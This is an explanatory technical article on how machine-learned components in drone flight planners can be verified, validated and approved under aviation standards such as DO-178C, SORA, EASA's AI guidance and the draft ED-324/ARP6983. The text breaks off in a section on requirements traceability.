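# Verifying and validating machine learning in drone flight planning

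## How drone flights are planned and how aviation software is approved

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is a drone together with its control station, data links and supporting software. This software includes a flight planner, which sets the drone's route, altitudes and timing before take-off and may revise them in flight. Programmers have traditionally written planners as explicit rules and search procedures. Newer planners also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error in a simulator.

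Aviation authorities accept software largely because its developer can trace each written requirement to the code and then to a test that exercises it. Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are right for the intended use. Both depend on this traceability. When part of a flight planner is learned, the developer can trace requirements only partway, and how much traceability is lost depends on which part is learned.

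### From inputs to a filed route

AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a 2026 proposal for parcel deliveries over the city, which the delivery company Wing submitted to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The drones would serve addresses within six miles of their base, generally fly between 150 and 300 feet above the ground, and descend to 23 feet to lower a package weighing a few pounds. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, its planning software charts the safest route around obstacles and restricted airspace.

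The planner needs data on terrain and buildings, airspace restrictions, the weather forecast, where people are on the ground, the planned routes of other aircraft, and how much energy the battery holds. It also needs a model of the drone so that it doesn't plan a climb the drone can't make. Barrows, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations*, flew a hand-written NASA planner on a helicopter that stood in for an electric air taxi, among up to 330 simulated aircraft. They want a path to be feasible for the aircraft and the airspace, clear of traffic and bad weather, consistent with right-of-way rules, flexible enough to allow later changes, and as good as possible for the operator's business.

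Some of these inputs set limits. *TriDeliver* (2026), which plans deliveries shared between drones and couriers, counts a drone route as feasible only if the battery keeps a reserve of about 10% throughout and every parcel arrives in time. Its planner also routes around no-fly zones. *Physics-aware Truck and Drone Delivery Planning Using Optimization & Machine Learning* (2025) adds limits on altitude, climb rate, speed and acceleration. Others only make a route better or worse. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) scores the danger to pedestrians using the size of the area a crash would hit and its population density, and scores property damage and noise separately.

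A path planner can treat a limit as a strong preference. The planner in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) enters its constraints as penalties, weighted about ten times more heavily than the other terms it minimizes. Because the penalties are finite, if the only compliant detour is long enough, the path with the lowest total is one that breaks the rule. A planner that treats the same rule as a hard limit either finds a compliant route or reports that none exists.

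To compare candidate routes the planner needs a single number for each, and the formula that produces it is the cost function. Petit and Lussier Desbiens (2026), in *MOAR Planner*, give an unusually readable one. They built it for a drone that inspects power lines, which flies slower and much closer to obstacles than a delivery drone, but the form carries over:

$$J = k_S\,S + k_T\,T + k_E\,E$$

$S$, $T$ and $E$ are costs for safety, time and energy, and the three coefficients set how much each counts. Part of the safety cost depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the paper's example, this part is 1 (the maximum) below 1.2 metres, 0 beyond 3 metres, and falls smoothly in between, reaching about 0.33 at 2 metres.

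The coefficients change during the flight. Strong wind or a poor satellite fix raises the weight on safety, while a low battery raises the weight on time. Suppose the three coefficients start equal. With the wind risk at its maximum and no other risk present, the formulas give safety and energy 43% of the weight each and time 14%. With the battery risk at its maximum instead, time gets 57%, energy 43% and safety zero, so the term that rewards keeping a distance from obstacles has no effect. The drone still cannot plan a path through a cable, because the search excludes occupied positions, and the planner still assumes lower speeds near obstacles. A reviewer can find the loss of the safety term by reading two lines of algebra, but validation must determine whether it is acceptable.

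The planner then divides space into a graph, a set of positions joined by allowed moves, and searches for the lowest-cost route from start to goal. The standard method is A* (pronounced "A star"). *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) explains that A* repeatedly picks the position with the lowest sum of two quantities, the cost of getting there and an estimate of the cost still to come, and stops when it picks the goal. The estimate is called a heuristic. If it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost route in the graph. Petit and Lussier Desbiens use A* to search a graph of about 20,000 positions in around a hundredth of a second.

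Another search method, the rapidly-exploring random tree, grows branches at random through free space until one reaches the goal. The NASA planner uses a genetic algorithm when it has to change a route. It generates 20 candidate changes, ranks them by a fitness function (another name for a cost function), breeds new candidates from the better ones, and repeats this for 20 generations.

Finally, the operator has to tell others where the drone will go. The trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reported in June 2026 that Wing, Flytrex and other operators around Dallas–Fort Worth share their planned flights under an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21, and that their systems automatically adjust paths to prevent conflicts. A filed route is therefore provisional, and the planner may have to run again before take-off if the route conflicts with a competitor's earlier plan, or in flight if the wind changes.

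### What a neural network is, and where learning enters

Most learned components in recent planners are neural networks. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many examples, and the final weights determine what the network does.

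A ground-risk map shows how much danger a drone would pose to people below at each point above a city. A conventional program calculates this danger by multiplying four quantities: the area a falling drone would sweep, the density of people there, the chance that a hit would kill, and the rate at which such drones crash. Because a drone may land away from where it failed, the program simulates 500 falls for every point on the map, which takes hours. Pattison's *A Deep Learning Approach to Estimate Ground Risk and Plan Missions* (2024) ran this program on 248,000 combinations of drone, speed, altitude and surroundings, and trained a neural network to reproduce its results. The network produced a map of the Georgia Tech campus in seconds, and a modified A* search then used the map to find low-risk routes.

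The map differed from the slow program's by about 19% on average, and it tended to underestimate risk in the most dangerous places, which is worse than overestimating it. Along the route that the search chose, the error was only 10% for the peak risk and 2.4% for the average. This is encouraging, because a planner that avoids dangerous areas spends little time where the map is least accurate. But the buildings and population data used for training came from the same campus as the test, so the errors could be different in another city.

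Wind is a similar case. Buildings channel and slow the air, and a full fluid-dynamics simulation of a 1.2-kilometre stretch of city takes roughly eight hours, which is too long for planning a delivery. *GeoWind2Plan* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the average airflow around buildings for wind from one direction at one speed. For other directions, the software rotates the city map so that the wind matches the training direction, runs the network, and rotates the result back. For other speeds, it scales the result. This takes about three seconds. A conventional planner then builds several random search trees to find collision-free routes and adjusts each route to save energy.

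Qin and colleagues tested the finished routes in the full simulation. Compared with routes planned without regard to wind, they used 6.9% less energy in tailwinds, 12.7% less in headwinds and 4.5% less in crosswinds. These savings were 75% to 88% of what a planner with the true simulated wind could achieve. The results are for average flow, and the model leaves out gusts.

In this design, the network affects the estimate of energy used, and therefore any decision about battery reserve that relies on the estimate. It does not affect the rule about staying clear of buildings, which comes directly from the city map. The NASA flight test shows how a wrong estimate can affect a plan even when the planning rules stay the same. A fault in handling the forecast data gave the planner the wrong wind, sometimes more than 20 knots too light. Barrows and colleagues found that the planner mostly worked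 despite this, but it mispredicted some arrival times and issued unnecessary schedule changes. NASA's wind data did not come from a network, but a planner would use an inaccurate forecast from a network in the same way.

Learned models can also be used inside the search itself. *Learning Spatiotemporal Decision Priors for Efficient Path Planning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes two well-known examples. TransPath trains a network to improve the heuristic, or to mark the parts of the map where a good path probably lies. Neural A* trains a network to set the edge weights, which are the values A* adds up to compare routes. A heuristic that guesses too high can make A* return a worse route, but the graph still allows every move in that route, and a person still set each move's weight. If a network sets the weights, A* can work correctly and still return a route that nobody would have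 considered efficient.

The most thorough replacement drops the search and uses reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Point-to-Point UAV Navigation* (2025) contrasts this with learning from labelled examples, where the program has correct answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, the drone, usually a simulated one, tries an action, and the training program returns a reward that is higher for getting closer to the goal or moving smoothly and lower for entering a restricted zone. Over many attempts, the program adjusts the weights to favour actions that bring a higher total reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the drone's current observations and outputs its next action.

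In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026), for instance, the policy steers the drone in flight. It receives the drone's estimated state and the relative motion of the nearest obstacle, and outputs three numbers that command a velocity. The route is the path that results from these commands. To get a plan before take-off, an operator could run a policy in a simulator and record the path, but the simulator's accuracy would limit the quality of the plan.

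*Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2025) uses one reward term for staying out of no-fly zones and another for staying inside the permitted area. These terms shape the policy's weights during training, but they need not be present during flight and cannot by themselves stop the drone from entering a no-fly zone. The drone stays out if training went well and the situation resembles the ones it trained on.

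Published work covers some of these uses more than others. *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, a German Aerospace Center poster by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues, calls perception through sensors the key application of machine learning in drones and lists trajectory optimisation and motion planning among the others. Much of the evidence about assurance therefore concerns cameras and needs some adapting before it applies to route planning.

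### Is a learned planner non-deterministic?

A common objection to neural networks in aviation is that they are non-deterministic: the same input can give different outputs, so passing a test once proves little. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) similarly argues that approval assumes repeatable behaviour and that a network trained on data does not meet this assumption.

A network with fixed weights is usually deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for a given input, because its arithmetic doesn't change after training. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) restricts its method to deterministic models and excludes models that go on learning in service. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment* also describes its navigation policy as deterministic. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*,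 credits the FAA with the phrase "machine-learned, not machine learning" for models that have stopped learning.

Conventional planners can also fail the same standard. Barrows and colleagues ran one simulated scenario five times in about an hour, on the same virtual machine, with no wind and no pilot input. The first three runs were very similar, but in the fourth and fifth, the hand-written planner detected the conflict and proposed solutions earlier. The researchers suspect that background processes in Windows caused the difference. When they moved the software to a machine with a quarter of the processor cores and memory, the average time to finish a round of solutions rose from 6.7 to 31.9 seconds, and the type of solution offered varied more.

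There are exceptions. Some reinforcement-learning methods, including the one used in *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning*, learn a probability for each possible action. If the finished policy picks actions at random according to those probabilities, it will produce different routes on different runs. Always taking the most likely action removes the problem. Flaherty points out that graphics processors, which many networks run on, can vary in their timing. A late answer matters when the planner is revising a route in flight. Moving a trained network from the laboratory computer to the aircraft's can also change it slightly, for example by rounding the weights, so Durand and colleagues insist on measuring performance on the version that will fly.

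The stronger objection to neural networks is that their behavior is hard to predict. Repeating a test on a fixed network shows what it does for that input, but much less about what it does for similar inputs, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a version of this objection from a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, which found that the link from requirements to implementation becomes statistical. This is true even when the network always gives the same output for the same input.

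### The chain of evidence for conventional software

The main document for software aboard aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada all use it as the primary basis for approving commercial airborne software. A planner that runs on a server before take-off is ground software, for which the nearest counterpart is DO-278A. DO-278A covers software for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management, and its reasoning is similar to that of DO-178C. Whether an authority requires either document for a particular drone depends on the legal route to approval.

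A rule about battery reserve illustrates the reasoning. The system requirement might be that the drone shall land with at least 10% of a full charge. From this the developer derives the software requirement that the planner shall reject any route whose predicted energy use would leave less than that. The design specifies a function that adds up the predicted energy for each leg, subtracts the total from the charge at take-off and compares the remainder with the limit. A programmer turns the design into a few lines of code.

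Testers take both the tests and the expected results from the requirement rather than the code. For a drone that leaves fully charged, they would try routes predicted to use 89%, 90% and 91% of the battery, and check that the planner rejects only the 91% route. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. If a branch of the code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

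Throughout, the developer keeps records that link each item to the next, in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that tracing forwards from the requirements shows that the code addresses all of them, while tracing backwards from the code shows that every line has a purpose. Backward tracing is the main defence against behaviour that no requirement calls for.

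Nothing in this chain shows that 10% is the right reserve. If the winds over a particular river regularly drain more than that, a planner can pass every test and still lose drones in the water. That would be a failure of validation, even though verification had succeeded. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a more general framework, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, that reduces the whole argument to three properties. "Intent" means that the written behaviour matches what people want, "correctness" that the implementation matches the written behaviour, and "innocuity" that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. For the battery rule, these correspond to validating the 10%, testing the comparison and tracing the code backwards.

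How much of this work a developer must do depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers determine the level through a safety assessment before the software is developed. They list the ways each function could fail, classify the consequences, and assign a tolerable probability to each, usually one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. The level depends on the consequences of failure, whatever technology is used. For example, Luettig and colleagues' case study is a small network that recognises which device is plugged into an aircraft's electronics. It falls under level A when used for emergency lighting and level D when used for cabin lighting.

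The assurance level that software needs also depends on the rest of the system. Durand and colleagues assign level C to a network that finds runways in camera images, in a design where several other systems check its output before the aircraft acts on it. A learned planner might also qualify for a less demanding level if a plan checker, built as conventional software, tested each proposed plan against explicit rules before the drone received it.

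### Where the chain meets the weights

The requirements for a learned component must also state its operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and combinations of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the Houston deliveries, the ODD might include daytime, heights up to 300 feet, and winds below some limit. Durand and colleagues go further and ask for the expected proportion of each condition, because a failure rate means little without an estimate of how often the hard cases occur.

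They illustrate this with the runway detector. The requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, and an example run, deliberately cut short, estimated nearly 60 in 10,000. One remedy they offer is to shrink the domain by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. The idea also applies to flight planning, but the domain is harder to define. Their example domain had two dimensions, distance and glide angle, while a planner's input includes the layout of a whole city and the movements of everyone in it, which can't be described by a short list of ranges.

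Even with a good ODD, requirements do not trace to a trained model, which is the central gap in the chain. Durand and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, the model may have millions of weights, with different subsets active for different inputs, so nobody can isolate what a single weight does. Second, the weights come from the training data rather than from physics or the requirements, so a developer would have to trace the requirement to the data instead. Third, the intermediate layers compute quantities that often have no meaning a person can name.

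A planner that learns only to predict wind still compares the battery reserve with 10% in ordinary code that has an ordinary test. But the energy estimate used in that comparison can no longer be traced to requirements, and if the predicted headwind is too light, correct code will approve a route that cuts into the reserve. A planner that is a single trained policy has no separate comparison. The program that runs its network is short, mostly multiplication and addition in a loop. A developer could trace and test every line of it under DO-178C, but the same lines would run just as correctly with the weights of a planner that had never learned to turn back.

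## The approvals a learned flight planner must obtain

Aviation authorities examine a neural network flight planner only as part of approving a drone's design, an operator's flights, or a company that provides services to other operators. People call all of these approvals "certification", but the same trained planner can come under a different authority and get more or less scrutiny depending on whose computer it runs on.

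### Design, operation and service

Type certification approves an aircraft's design, including any software on board. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness requirements. The chain from requirements to code to tests applies most fully here, though small drones often face a lighter version. In 2022 the FAA gave a type certificate to a delivery drone, the Matternet M2, largely because the manufacturer had flown it for many hours without a serious failure. To meet the software criterion, the manufacturer had to test all software that could affect safety, control its versions and track faults. A learned planner could meet that criterion about as easily as a hand-written one, but the flights would be good evidence only for routes like the ones flown.

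Most drones in Europe fly without a type certificate. Regulation (EU) 2019/947 puts low-risk flights within the pilot's sight in an "open" category, which needs no authorisation. It puts the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, in a "certified" category. Most deliveries fall into the "specific" category between these two, where the operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. To get one, the operator usually carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

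The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this class. The operator also finds an air risk class, from "a" to "d", based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A table combines the two classes into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which determines how strong the operator's evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures must be.

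In version 2.5 of SORA, a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second starts in ground risk class 4 over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and in class 5 over land with up to 500. With no mitigations and an air risk class of "b", class 4 leads to SAIL III and class 5 to SAIL IV. Under EASA's guidance, the agency must verify the drone's design at SAIL IV, and the drone needs a type certificate at SAIL V and VI. The route therefore helps determine how much evidence the operator needs. If the planner might divert a drone over a denser suburb, the operator must either include that suburb in the assessment or prevent the planner from routing the drone over it.

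U-space service providers need their own approval. Regulation (EU) 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 and covers U-space, the parts of European airspace that a member state designates for organised drone traffic. An operator there must get authorisation for each flight from a certified U-space service provider. The provider compares the requested flight with airspace restrictions and with flights it has already authorised, and it may propose an alternative if it can't approve the request. A learned planner could generate these alternatives. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists managing conflicts in U-space among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

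| Where the planner runs | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On the drone | Approval of the design: a type certificate, EASA design verification or a declaration, depending on risk | A type certificate or an exemption now; a manufacturer's declaration under proposed Part 108 |
| In the operator's office | The operator's authorisation, usually through SORA | A waiver, exemption or air carrier approval now; a permit or certificate under proposed Part 108 |
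| At a service provider | A U-space service provider's certificate, in designated airspace | Case-by-case review now; a certificate under proposed Part 146 |

Many planners will fall into more than one row, for example if a server chooses the route and a smaller program on the drone revises it in flight. The developer then has to show that the server and the program work together, and may have to show this to two authorities.

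A planner used in the operator's office might count as only a tool. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs without such a check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. An operator could use a plan checker for this verification, but the check isn't independent if it calculates battery use with the same learned wind forecast as the planner, because any error in the forecast will affect both.

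### The unfinished American rules

Operators in the United States fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under "a patchwork of waivers and exemptions", as the industry association AUVSI puts it in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace this patchwork with two sets of rules. Part 108 would cover the drones and their operators, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply them with automated data services.

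The proposed Part 108 would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted standards, and would not need a type certificate. The operator would need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. The operator would also have to use a Part 146 provider, or become one, to keep its planned flights clear of other drones.

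Neither part is in force. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publishing the proposal to issue a final rule, until 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA missed that deadline. The morning after the deadline, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

The delay matters to planner developers because the FAA may still change the right-of-way rules. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast.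 In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this question.

A programmer could make such a change to a hand-written planner in a few lines and rerun the affected tests. If a policy learned the old rule through reinforcement learning, the developer may have to change the reward, retrain the policy and repeat the verification, because retraining can alter how the planner behaves in situations unrelated to right of way.

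### EASA's levels and its first proposal

Europe's approval routes contain no specific requirements for machine learning yet, but EASA is working to add them. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data, documentation and human oversight. These apply to aviation indirectly, through an article that amends the EU's main aviation safety law, so EASA has to turn them into aviation rules.

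EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. At Level 0 it processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial guide on a website for drone operators, subdivides Levels 1 and 2. Level 1A supplies information, and 1B supports a decision, for example by suggesting better routes. At Level 2A the person directs the system's automatic decisions, and at 2B the person supervises a system that collaborates more freely.

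The same network could therefore be at any level from 1 to 3. If it offers three routes and a dispatcher picks one, it is at Level 1. If it files a route itself while the dispatcher watches and can intervene, it is at Level 2. If it replans for a whole fleet with nobody watching, it is at Level 3. A planner that revises dozens of routes at once while one person supervises is harder to classify. The operator might call this Level 2, but the supervisor may not have time to understand a new route before the drone starts flying it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

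EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a consultation document with no legal force. The notice sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses.

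A second proposal would apply the general specifications to each area of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not yet issued it in September. This proposal matters more to drone developers than the first. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the rules on drone operations and on U-space among those the agency intends to amend, so the changes could affect planners in the operator's office and at a service provider as well as those on board.

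### Planners that the first proposal leaves out

The first proposal covers supervised learning, where the training data include the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, where a program looks for patterns without them. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA is leaving reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later. 120magl lists further exclusions: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools that no person independently checks.

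These limits exclude the planners that depend most on learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator to steer the drone is excluded because of how it was trained, even if its weights are fixed after training. Any planner that reroutes drones without human oversight is excluded because it is at Level 3. A network trained on labelled examples to predict wind or ground risk could qualify, provided that its failure couldn't be catastrophic and the whole planner is at Level 1 or 2.

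It is less clear whether the proposal would cover a conventional search that uses a learned heuristic. Waller's slides classify search and optimisation as "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches to AI, and define hybrid AI as any mixture of approaches. On that reading, an A* search guided by a neural network is a hybrid, and the proposal would exclude it if its safety impact were high. That would be odd, because the network has less influence in such a search than in a planner that is a single trained policy. A developer might avoid the problem by treating the network as a separate component with its own requirements, but EASA would have to agree.

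A plan checker could also bring a learned planner within the proposal's scope. If the checker reliably rejects any route that comes too close to other traffic, the worst result of a bad plan may be a late delivery rather than a collision with a helicopter.

EASA has begun to cover the missing techniques in a separate guidance series, the AI Concept Papers. Issue 02 (March 2024) covers Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit facts and rules) and Level 3.

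The Concept Papers are guidance, so they don't bind anyone directly. But EASA can write a special condition, a requirement for one product with a feature that the existing rules don't cover. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA says it already applies the first two papers to certification projects in this way. For now, the developer of a learned planner on a type-certified drone should expect to negotiate the planner's requirements with EASA case by case. If the planner was trained with reinforcement learning, the developer has only a proposed paper to start from.

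### The W-shaped process, step by step

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in a learned component's data, training and resulting behaviour. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with the left side running from system requirements down to code and the right side going back up through tests at each stage. EASA's version for machine learning has two Vs side by side. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on chips for running neural networks, the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly.

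Suppose a developer wants to use a network to predict the wind between buildings. The steps would run roughly as follows.

1. The developer starts from a system requirement, such as landing with at least 10% of the battery left. It works out what the network must achieve for the system to meet this, perhaps a headwind error below 2 metres per second in 95% of cases. It also defines the ODD, which here might be certain heights, wind speeds and types of neighbourhood.
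2. It collects and prepares data covering the ODD, and keeps some of them aside for testing.
3. It chooses the structure of the network, the measure of error and the rule for when training stops.
4. It trains the network.
5. It tests the trained model on data that played no part in training. This shows whether the model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs as on familiar ones. The developer also checks that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. This completes the first V.
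6. It converts the model into the form that will run in service.
7. It repeats the tests on the converted model and its actual hardware, since the conversion may have changed the results.
8. Someone independent reviews the data and the training, and the developer tests the complete planner against the original requirement about the battery.

These steps produce evidence about the data, the training procedure and the measured results, but not about individual weights. Some steps also need rethinking for reinforcement learning, which uses a simulator and a reward instead of a set of correct answers. The developer would have to justify both the simulator and the reward, and a mistake in either could teach the planner the wrong behaviour without showing up in the test results.

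Good test results may not be enough even for supervised learning. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out that no finite test set can show that a network is correct across a very large range of inputs. They avoid this problem for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, where a huge table already gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. They train a small network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every entry, and store the network's mistakes in a much smaller table. The finished system checks the small table first, so it gives the right advice at every point on the grid.

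A flight planner has no such table, because nobody has listed the correct route for every city, weather forecast and set of other flights. The method might suit a single component, such as Pattison's ground-risk network. A developer could store corrections for the training cases where the network was most wrong, but these would not help with cases in a new city, which nobody would have calculated.

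### ED-324/ARP6983

The W-shaped process leaves many practical decisions to the developer, such as what records to keep and how much testing is enough at each assurance level. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards body, is writing a standard for these decisions, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee aims to have authorities recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which means that an applicant who followed it would satisfy the corresponding rules. Applicants could still propose a different method.

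The standard isn't out yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The August 2025 draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, so it could in principle cover a planner that runs on the drone or on a server. It treats a model and the data processing around it as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent", and connects this unit to the existing standards for the rest of the system. The developer must first carry out the usual safety assessment. If the constituent needs a design assurance level higher than C, or the equivalent for ground systems, the developer can't use the standard.

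The draft also covers only supervised learning and models that don't change in service. A planned second edition would add other techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE lists a report on what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of 30 June 2027, but the report will analyse the gaps rather than set a standard to fill them. Developers of reinforcement-learning planners are therefore unlikely to have an agreed industry standard before the second half of 2027, and they could wait much longer.

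Practical experience also extends only to about level C. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that machine learning can fit within conventional assurance up to that level in selected cases, such as a network that recognises runway signs. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. Reading a runway sign is easier to assess than planning a route, because each image has one correct answer and a person can label it in seconds.

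### The FAA and Overarching Properties

The FAA has so far published plans and research on learned software but has not proposed a rule comparable to EASA's. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, Version 1 (2024), sets out non-binding principles. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. For now, an applicant must agree with the FAA on how to show that a learned component is safe.

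An earlier plan, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, describes two ways to do this. In a process-based method, such as DO-178C, the applicant completes a predefined set of activities. In a property-based method, the applicant shows that the finished product has certain properties, and can choose the evidence. The W-shaped process and ED-324 are mostly process-based. The leading property-based method is Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. Under this framework, which Luettig and colleagues describe, the applicant argues for intent (the specified behaviour is the right one), correctness (the product matches that behaviour) and innocuity (anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm).

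Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe the fullest recent trial of the method in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report. They had previously applied the method to a level D system, whose failure would have only minor consequences. This time they chose a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, and assumed level A. Cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and conventional software uses these estimates to steer.

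Paul and colleagues examined how the complete system, the part that interprets the camera images, and the network itself could fail. They then wrote requirements for the risks they found, including one for the conventional software that receives the network's output. They consider the results promising but want further work on robustness and practicality. Their arguments cover only supervised learning, and the report does not represent FAA policy. The report shows that engineers can set out an argument at level A, but no authority has had to accept an argument of this kind for a real aircraft.

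For the intent argument, the developer of a planner with a learned wind forecast would have to show that a 10% battery reserve is enough. For the correctness argument, the developer would combine tests of the forecast with evidence that the planner still keeps the reserve when the forecast is somewhat wrong. Innocuity is harder to show, because a reviewer can't trace the model's weights back to requirements. The developer would have to limit the harm that any unexpected output could do, for example by replacing an implausibly light headwind with a cautious estimate.

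The best argument for a defined process is that it lets an authority compare applicants. An authority can train its staff to look for the same records each time, and a developer knows in advance how much work to expect. A fixed list of activities also makes it harder to leave out inconvenient evidence. But a developer can complete every activity and still have an unsafe planner, particularly if the activities were designed for a simpler kind of model. The process under development also doesn't currently cover reinforcement learning or levels A and B.

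Overarching Properties has no such restriction in principle, so a developer with an unusual planner could start building an argument now. However, someone at the authority must judge whether the argument is sound without a standard list to compare it with. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree, and a well-written argument may persuade them more than it should. The two methods also overlap more than their descriptions suggest, since a convincing case for correctness would need much the same data and test results that the W-shaped process produces. Overarching Properties seems most useful for questions that the W-shaped process handles poorly, such as whether the requirements were right and what happens when the network does something unexpected.

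### Military drones

Military drones usually fall outside these civil rules. NATO's STANAG 4671 sets common airworthiness requirements for military fixed-wing drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, so that one country can more easily accept another's approval. The original 2009 version excludes "non-deterministic" flight, which it defines as flight whose profile is not determined in advance or in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. NATO has since moved the requirements into a separate publication, AEP-4671, whose Edition B dates from 2019. A developer should check whether the edition its customer applies keeps this exclusion.

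Engineers use "non-deterministic" in a different sense. A network with fixed weights is usually deterministic in their sense, yet the drone's crew may have no idea what it will do next. If a learned planner chooses a route before take-off and the crew can inspect it, the flight profile is determined in advance, and the exclusion would not seem to apply. If the planner chooses a new route in flight, whether the exclusion applies may depend on whether the crew sees and understands the route in time. A hand-written planner that reroutes the drone without warning would have the same problem.

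## Stating what a correct flight plan is

A developer seeking any of these approvals must first write down what the planner has to do. General requirements are no harder to write for a learned planner than for a conventional one. For example, "The planner shall keep every route out of closed airspace" is a good requirement for either. The difficulty with a learned planner comes at the next step, when the developer would normally turn that requirement into instructions for a programmer.

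### Where the chain breaks

DO-178C has two layers of software requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. For example, a low-level requirement might be to compare every leg of the route with every closed airspace zone and reject the route if any leg enters one.

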